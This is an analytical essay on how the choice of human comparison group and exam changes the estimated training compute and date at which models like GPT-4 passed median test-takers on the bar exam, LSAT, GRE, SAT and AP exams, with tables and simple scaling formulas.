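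Exam scores do carry some information about ability. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on the bar exam, which was evidence of a real improvement in answering legal questions. There is also some evidence that models reach correct answers partly through relevant reasoning, not only through unrelated shortcuts. Ku graded AI-written reasoning on LSAT questions by whether it assessed each answer choice correctly and for the same reason as the official explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, reasoning that led to the right answer averaged 0.89, compared with 0.47 for reasoning that led to a wrong one. However, what a model writes may not fully reflect how it reached its answer.

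The argument is much stronger for jobs. Exams favor skills that can be tested in a few hours and graded consistently. As Martínez notes, the UBE tests general legal principles, not the law of any particular state, and lawyers don't spend their days answering multiple-choice questions. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, he says GPT-4's weaker essays suggest that language models struggle with tasks closer to a lawyer's daily work. But the exam's essays aren't very close to that work either, since candidates write them from memory in half an hour.

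States use the bar exam to license lawyers, but a passing score is better evidence of legal ability in a person than in a model. People who pass have usually also finished law school, and human abilities tend to be correlated. An exam can leave out most of a lawyer's job and still be useful if people who do well on the tested part tend to do well on the rest.

Even among people, exam scores are a limited guide to ability. Law schools use the LSAT to help predict first-year grades, which it does moderately well. There is much less evidence on whether people with higher bar exam scores become better lawyers. If the correlation between LSAT scores and grades were 0.4, someone one standard deviation above the mean on the LSAT, at the 84th percentile, would be expected to get grades only 0.4 standard deviations above the mean, at about the 66th percentile. Predictions about work many years later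 would be even less certain.

A correlation measured in people can't simply be applied to a model, because the model may lack the untested abilities that usually come with a high score. On the Thai mock bar exam, some models wrote good answers to two essay questions and a very poor one to the third. Exam scores and the quality of legal work probably correlate strongly across models, since newer models tend to be better at both, but a model with a 298 might still do better or worse legal work than a person with the same score. To find out, researchers would need to give both the same legal work and have lawyers grade it without knowing who wrote it.

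## How the comparison group moves the crossing point

Even if a score of 298 means the same thing for GPT-4 as for a law graduate, the point at which AI passed the median bar candidate depends on which candidates we count. The median score is about 264 among people who take the exam in February, 282 in July, 288 among first-time takers, and 301 among first-time takers who passed. By current estimates, matching the highest of these medians takes about 2.5 times as much training compute as matching the lowest. The choice of group probably changes the date AI passed the median by a year at most, and possibly not at all.

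### A formula for the shift

The simplest way to relate exam scores to compute is a straight line:

S = a + b × log₁₀(C)

S is the scaled score and C is training compute. The slope b is the number of points that models gain for each order of magnitude of compute, and a sets the height of the line. To find the crossing point for a group with median score H, put H in place of S and solve for the compute:

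log₁₀(C) = (H − a) / b

If we switch to a group whose median is ΔS points higher, H is the only thing that changes, so:

shift in the crossing point = ΔS / b orders of magnitude

For example, if models gain 100 points each time compute increases tenfold, a comparison group with a median 20 points higher moves the crossing point by 0.2 orders of magnitude, so a model needs 10^0.2 ≈ 1.6 times as much compute to reach it. The choice of group matters less on exams where scores rise faster with compute.

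### Why fit scores and not percentiles

The formula works with scaled scores but not with percentiles, because a percentile point is worth a different number of exam points in different parts of the distribution. Suppose five successive models each score 30 points higher than the one before. The conversion table in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance* gives these ranks among first-time takers:

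| UBE score | Percentile | Gain over previous model |
|---|---|---|
| 230 | 5th | |
| 260 | 22nd | 17 |
| 290 | 53rd | 31 |
| 320 | 82nd | 29 |
| 350 | 96th | 14 |

If an AI's score rose by the same amount each time, its progress on a chart of percentiles would seem to speed up near the median, where test-takers' scores are crowded together, and slow down afterwards.

A line fitted to percentiles also gives impossible results. GPT-3.5 is at the 2nd percentile of first-time takers and GPT-4 is at the 62nd. The same gain per order of magnitude of compute would put a model with ten times GPT-4's compute at about the 128th percentile. Compared with passers, GPT-3.5 is at the 0th percentile, but so is a candidate who scored 269, one point below the pass mark. The percentile therefore doesn't show how far below the passers GPT-3.5 scored.

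Scaled scores are also imperfect, because going from 213 to 243 may not take the same improvement in legal ability as going from 298 to 328. But a scaled score doesn't change when we change the comparison group, which is what we need here.

### How much compute the two models used

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute, citing competition and safety, so the slope depends on outside estimates. Epoch AI's *Compute-intensive models*, a public table of large AI systems, lists training compute of about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations for GPT-3.5 and about 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, with a 90% confidence interval for GPT-4 of 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ operations gives the same figure for GPT-4 and labels it a low-precision estimate based on the training hardware and duration.

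The table marks both estimates as speculative, which Epoch AI defines as accurate within a factor of 30 in either direction. The top of that range must be too high for GPT-3.5, since 30 times its estimate would be more than three times GPT-4's compute.

Taken at face value, they mean that GPT-4 used 8.1 times as much compute as GPT-3.5, or 0.91 orders of magnitude more. Its bar exam score was 85 points higher, so:

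b = (298 − 213) / 0.91 ≈ 93 points per order of magnitude

### Crossing points on the bar exam

The February and July medians come from the Illinois charts, and the medians for first-time takers and passers come from Martínez's bell curve. The table shows how far each median is from GPT-3.5's score, as a percentage of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the compute at which the line reaches it. For example, the February median is (264 − 213) / 85 = 60% of the way.

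| Comparison group | Median score | Position between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Estimated compute at the crossing point |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | 264 | 60% | 0.9 × 10²⁵ |
| July takers | 282 | 81% | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| First-time takers | 287.6 | 88% | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| First-time takers who passed | about 301 | 104% | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |

The median score of first-time takers is 23.6 points higher than that of February takers, which moves the crossing point up by 0.25 orders of magnitude, or 1.8 times the compute. The median for passers is 37 points higher than for February takers, which moves it up by 0.40 orders of magnitude, or 2.5 times the compute.

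The positions in the third column don't depend on the compute estimates. If Epoch AI revised both figures tomorrow, the July median would still be 81% of the way from one score to the other. The last column would change, and so would the factors between groups:

| GPT-4's compute relative to GPT-3.5's | Points per order of magnitude | February to first-time takers | February to passers |
|---|---|---|---|
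| 3.2 times (low end for GPT-4) | 169 | 1.4 times the compute | 1.7 times |
| 8.1 times (central estimates) | 93 | 1.8 times | 2.5 times |
| 17 times (high end for GPT-4) | 69 | 2.2 times | 3.4 times |
| 30 times (Redwood Research's upper guess for effective compute) | 58 | 2.6 times | 4.4 times |

The first three rows keep GPT-3.5's estimate fixed, so they understate the uncertainty. Even so, the 90% interval for GPT-4 alone spans a factor of more than five, while the choice of comparison group changes the crossing point by a factor of 2.5 on the central estimates. The amount of compute it took to match bar candidates is therefore more uncertain because of the compute estimates than because of the choice of comparison group.

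### From compute to dates

No model was released at 60% or 81% of the way from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so the crossing date is the release date of the first model to score above the median candidate. That model is GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, whether the comparison group is February takers, July takers or first-time takers. OpenAI's mistake in choosing the February chart changed GPT-4's percentile by almost 30 points but did not change the crossing date.

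The median score for passers is about 301. That is only 13 points above the median for first-time takers, but it is three points above GPT-4's score, so the crossing moves to a later model. That model is hard to identify because the results for later systems mostly cover only the multiple-choice half. If we assume that they matched GPT-4's 140 on the written half, Claude 2 would have scored just below 301 in July 2023. Claude 3 Opus, with 85% of the multiple-choice questions right, would have scored about 312 in March 2024, which would delay the crossing by a year.

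But three points is a small margin. With the tailored prompt that Martínez tried on the multiple-choice half, GPT-4's total would be about 304. A standard deviation of 31 for first-time takers, which may be closer to the truth than 35, would lower the passers' median to about 299. If the pass mark is 260, the lowest in use, GPT-4 is above the median. So it's quite possible that GPT-4 scored above the median of this group too, and the year's delay is uncertain.

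Release dates move in jumps, so a group can change a lot without changing the date, or change slightly and move it by a year. To get a smoother measure, divide the shift in compute by the speed at which compute grows:

shift in years = ΔS / (b × g)

Here g is the growth in training compute in orders of magnitude per year. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner puts it at about 0.5 for the largest models. Changing the comparison group from February takers to first-time takers then delays the crossing point by 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5 years, and changing it from February takers to passers delays it by about ten months. These are probably overestimates, because better algorithms also raise scores. Aschenbrenner notes that GPT-3.5 came out less than a year before GPT-4. If models gain 85 points a year, they close the 37-point gap between February takers and passers in just over five months.

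### How wide the human range is

Some arguments about AI progress depend less on when AI passes the median person than on how long it takes to go from the level of the weakest people to that of the strongest. One way to measure this range is the gap between a group's 10th and 90th percentile scores. The scores below come from interpolating in Martínez's conversion table, and dividing each gap by 93 converts it to compute.

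| Comparison group | 10th percentile | 90th percentile | Width in points | Width in orders of magnitude | Increase in compute to cross it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | 231 | 300 | 69 | 0.74 | 5.5 times |
| July takers | 242 | 320 | 78 | 0.84 | 6.9 times |
| First-time takers | 242 | 334 | 92 | 0.99 | 9.7 times |
| First-time takers who passed | 277 | 340 | 63 | 0.68 | 4.7 times |

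GPT-3.5's score of 213 is below the 10th percentile of every group. GPT-4's 298 is two points short of the 90th percentile of February takers, so compared with that group, AI went from below the 10th percentile to almost the 90th in one generation. GPT-4's score is 22 points short of the 90th percentile of July takers, 36 short for first-time takers and 42 short for those who passed.

Passers have the narrowest range because the pass mark removes the lower part of the distribution. AI enters their range late, at 277, and leaves it last, at 340, but crosses it with the smallest increase in compute. So the claim that AI "went through the human range quickly" can be true partly because the pass mark excluded most of that range.

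The width for first-time takers is probably too large, because it is based on the standard deviation of 35. A standard deviation of 31 would give a width of about 79 points, or a factor of 7 in compute, which is about the same as for July takers.

Adding people without legal training to the comparison group would greatly lower the 10th-percentile score but barely change the scores of the best candidates. The human range would be much wider, so AI would have taken longer to cross it.

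### The two halves of the bar exam

GPT-4's total of 298 is made up of 158 on multiple choice and 140 on the written half, and only the multiple-choice score is high for a human candidate. GPT-3.5 scored 116 on multiple choice and 97 on the written half. The two halves therefore improved by almost the same amount, 42 and 43 points, but the written half started 19 points lower.

Examiners scale scores on the written half to match the multiple-choice half, so we can take half of each group's median total as its median on either part.

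| Comparison group | Median on each half | Multiple choice: position between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Written half: position between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | 132 | 38% | 81% |
| July takers | 141 | 60% | 102% |
| First-time takers | 143.8 | 66% | 109% |
| First-time takers who passed | about 150.5 | 82% | 124% |

For first-time takers, the line reaches the multiple-choice median at about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations and the written median at about 2.5 × 10²⁵, a factor of about 2.4 apart. That gap is nearly as large as the one between February takers and passers on the whole exam.

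The comparison group matters much more for the date on the written half. GPT-4 beat only the February median there, so a researcher who used the February chart would conclude that AI had passed the median candidate on essays in March 2023, while one who used first-time takers would conclude that it hadn't yet. The grading matters at least as much. If the graders were too generous by a quarter of a mark per answer, GPT-4's written score would be 131, just below even the February median. The later results from Anthropic and Descrybe are for multiple-choice questions, so they don't show when AI passed the median candidate on essays.

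### The LSAT, GRE, SAT and AP exams

The same calculation gives earlier crossing points for the academic exams than for the bar exam. For the LSAT and the older GRE figures, the medians below are estimates based on the percentiles of nearby scores, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

| Exam and human table | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Median | Position between the models | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
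| LSAT, percentiles OpenAI used | 149 | 163 | about 151.5 | 18% | 0.4 × 10²⁵ |
| LSAT, newest table | 149 | 163 | about 154 | 36% | 0.5 × 10²⁵ |
| GRE Quantitative, percentiles OpenAI used | 147 | 163 | about 154 | 44% | 0.6 × 10²⁵ |
| GRE Quantitative, newest table | 147 | 163 | about 160 | 81% | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |

On the GRE, updating the percentile table raises the compute required to reach the median by a factor of 2.2, a larger increase than from replacing February bar exam takers with first-time takers. Whether the text-only version of GPT-4 had crossed the GRE median also depends on which table is used.

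GPT-3.5 already scored above the median on both sections of the SAT, whether the comparison group is SAT takers or all US students in the last two years of high school. The crossing therefore came before GPT-3.5. We can only guess where, because the two scores we have for each section are both above the median and we would have to extend the line backward from them.

The choice of exam thus matters more than the choice of group. On the older table, the median LSAT taker corresponds to about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and the median first-time bar taker to four times that. Anyone claiming that AI reached "the median human" at some amount of compute needs to name both the exam and the group.

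An AP mark gives only a range of percentiles. In AP Chemistry, GPT-3.5 was somewhere between the 22nd and 46th percentiles and GPT-4 between the 71st and 88th, so the median student falls between the two models. To place the median more exactly, we can convert the ends of these ranges to standard deviations, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. GPT-3.5 is then 0.10 to 0.77 standard deviations below the mean, and GPT-4 is 0.55 to 1.18 above it.

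- If GPT-3.5 was at the top of its band and GPT-4 at the top of its own, the median is 0.10 / (0.10 + 1.18) ≈ 8% of the way between them.
- If both were at the bottom, it is 0.77 / (0.77 + 0.55) ≈ 58% of the way.

The crossing point could be anywhere from 3.0 × 10²⁴ to 8.7 × 10²⁴ operations, a range of nearly a factor of three. In Calculus BC, the interval has no useful limits. GPT-4's band runs from the 43rd to the 59th percentile, so GPT-4 may or may not have crossed the median. GPT-3.5's band starts at zero, so GPT-3.5 could be any distance below the median.

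### Why two models are not enough

A straight line can pass exactly through any two points, so the fit doesn't show whether a line is the right shape. The line must be wrong at high scores. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, a 2025 model from xAI, took 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and for that amount our line predicts a bar exam score of about 423 out of 400. Epoch AI relates benchmark scores to compute with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. A straight line can at best approximate the steep middle part.

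The LSAT allows a stricter check of the trend because scores are also available for later models. The scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 imply a gain of about 15 LSAT points for each tenfold increase in training compute. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, used about 5.2 × 10²⁴ training operations according to *Compute-intensive models*, which is twice GPT-3.5's figure and a quarter of GPT-4's. On that trend it would score about 154, but it scored 180 in Ku's tests.

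Epoch AI marks its estimate of DeepSeek-R1's training compute as confident, meaning within a factor of three. Tripling the estimate raises the predicted score only to about 161. The LSAT version Ku used had no logic games, which could account for part of the difference, but hardly for 19 points or more. Most of the rest presumably comes from R1's training as a reasoning model, which total training compute doesn't capture.

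Claude 2 is an exception too, though it isn't a reasoning model. It answered about as many of the bar exam's multiple-choice questions correctly as GPT-4, but its estimated compute is 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a fifth of GPT-4's. This estimate is speculative, so the discrepancy might come from an error in the estimate rather than from the model.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 probably also differ in their training data and methods, though OpenAI has disclosed little about either. Aschenbrenner roughly guesses that better algorithms produced half of the growth in effective compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4, measured in orders of magnitude. If the same was true between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, only about half of the 85-point gain came from raw compute. A developer who kept the methods fixed would then gain about 47 points for each tenfold increase in compute, rather than 93. Matching passers instead of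 February takers would require about six times the compute, rather than 2.5 times.

OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, on average, before and after further training on human feedback. That training could still have improved its essays.

A better estimate of the slope would need exam scores from several models that share the same methods and differ only in size. OpenAI did this for other measures while it was building GPT-4. It trained smaller models with at most a 10,000th of GPT-4's compute and fitted a curve to their *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on a set of OpenAI's own computer code:

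L(C) = A × C^B + L₀

L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. For a set of short programming problems, OpenAI fitted a similar curve to the average logarithm of the success rate, using models with at most a 1,000th of GPT-4's compute. That prediction was also fairly accurate on most of the problems.

OpenAI's report has no such series for the exams, and a forecast based on one could still fail. On a task about judging whether a past decision was reasonable, performance fell with increasing size across several smaller models, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

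### Arguments about the speed of progress

The best-known use of these percentiles as evidence of rapid progress is Aschenbrenner's claim in Situational Awareness that AI often went from well below the median to the top of the human range in one step. On the bar exam, the claim holds only with the February chart. Among first-time takers, the step to GPT-4 was from the 2nd percentile to the 62nd, which is only slightly above the median. Among passers, GPT-4 didn't clearly reach the median.

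The correction weakens his wider argument less. He expected effective compute to grow about 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, and inferred that AI would improve again by as much as it had between GPT-2 and GPT-4. That inference depends on how much AI improves with each tenfold increase in effective compute, and an 85-point gain on the bar exam is the same whichever candidates GPT-4 is ranked against. He also called comparing AI with human intelligence "difficult and flawed", and presented his school-age labels as a rough analogy.

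However, exam scores can't support his argument over the full 100,000-fold increase, which is five orders of magnitude. If GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times GPT-3.5's effective compute, as Redwood Research guesses, the bar exam line reaches the maximum score of 400 between 1.2 and 1.8 orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4. Over the remaining three or more orders of magnitude, the exam could not measure any improvement, whatever the comparison group.

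Redwood Research estimates a gain of about one standard deviation of human ability per order of magnitude of effective compute. This measure depends on the comparison group's spread, not on its median, so the same gain looks larger in a narrower group. If we estimate the spread of each bar exam group from its 10th and 90th percentiles, GPT-4's gain is 2.4 standard deviations among first-time takers, 2.8 among July takers, 3.2 among February takers and 3.4 among passers. On SAT Math, the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is about 0.7 standard deviations among SAT users and 0.8 among all older high-school students.

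The choice of comparison group can change the estimated speed by up to 40% on the bar exam and about 15% on SAT Math. The choice of exam matters more, since the gain on the bar exam is at least three times the gain on SAT Math. Redwood Research's error bars are wide enough to cover the choice of group, but they may not cover the choice of exam, because Redwood based its estimate on LSAT, SAT and GRE gains, which were all smaller than the gain on the bar exam.

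The campaign group PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, has also used the percentiles. It argues that progress has outrun forecasts, noting that the predicted date for a weak form of artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from 2057 to 2026 in about three years. PauseAI lists scoring over 75% on the SAT among the conditions for weak AGI, and it counts GPT-4's "93%" in reading and "89%" in math as meeting that condition.

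Those two figures are OpenAI's percentiles, not shares of the available points. GPT-4 scored 710 and 700 out of 800, which is above 75% by either measure, so the mix-up doesn't affect PauseAI's conclusion about GPT-4. It could affect the date of the crossing, though. If the threshold is the 75th percentile, GPT-3.5 passes in reading for both comparison groups, but its math score of 590 is at the 73rd percentile among SAT users and the 79th among all students in the last two years of high school. The crossing is therefore in March 2023 when the comparison is with SAT users and in late 2022 when it is with all students in those two years.

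Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, reproduced OpenAI's chart in a post about how fast AI was improving. He called the chart "a bit misleading" because the models could have memorized some of the questions and because Martínez had found problems with the bar exam percentile. Only the bar exam objection is about the comparison group. Memorized questions would change the score itself, which would change both the slope b and the crossing point.

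### The older debate about the human range

People were arguing about how fast AI would pass through the human range well before GPT-4. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the gap between an ordinary person and a genius is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a person, so AI should cross it quickly. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) contrasts this argument with data collected by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, in which computers took decades to go from mediocre to the best human performance in one field after another.

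AI took more than 30 years to cross the range of human performance in Go, from before 1987 to 2017, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). In image classification, AI Impacts found that AI took only three years to go from untrained to trained human performance on ImageNet.

Grace's explanation is that human brains are nearly identical compared with the range of possible brains, so getting from weak to strong human performance might take little engineering. But people would differ visibly in performance whether or not brains were hard to improve. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* therefore concludes that the width of the human range implies little about the pace of AI unless we know what causes the variation.

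AI Impacts' *Range of human performance*, an index of its case studies last edited in October 2022, lists board games, StarCraft and the diagnosis of an eye disease, but no exams. Its evidence therefore doesn't depend on exam percentiles, but the choice of comparison group matters at least as much. Its figure of 30 years for Go covers the range from beginners to above the world's best professionals, while the bar exam widths start at the 10th percentile of people who have studied law for years. If AI Impacts had counted only from weak to strong professionals, the crossing time in Go would have been far shorter. Comparing a tenfold increase in compute on the bar exam with three decades of Go therefore doesn't show that AI now moves through the human range many times faster.

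The LSAT supports that conclusion better. GPT-3.5, released in November 2022, scored 149, somewhat below the median. DeepSeek-R1, released about 26 months later, scored 180, the maximum. The choice of comparison group can change GPT-3.5's percentile, from the 40th to the 33rd on the newest table, but it barely affects a perfect score, which no one can exceed. On this test, AI went from below average to the top of the scale in years, not decades. A perfect score is still well short of genius, however, since about one test in 670 receives one.

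### Measuring speed without percentiles

More recent work on the speed of progress often avoids human rankings. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, instead uses the time people need to complete a task. METR's researchers had skilled people attempt tasks from a set of 170, mostly in software and research engineering, and estimated how long each would take someone who knows the field but not the project. They also tested 12 models released between 2019 and 2025. A model's 50% *time horizon* is the length, measured in human time, of the tasks it completes about half the time.

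The choice of people still affects the result. If METR had recruited people who took twice as long on every task, every model's horizon would double, but the growth rate would stay the same. AI would reach any given horizon, such as one working day, one doubling time earlier. Likewise, in the bar exam formula, a different group changes H but not b. The growth rate would change only if the slower people were slowed by a larger factor on long tasks than on short ones.

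Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score and has no human comparison group. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The acceleration began around April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizons sped up later that year. Epoch AI also compared the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, using the benchmarks that mattered in each period, and found large gains in both. Choosing different human test-takers would not change these results. But neither analysis shows when AI passed people, because that requires a human score to compare with.
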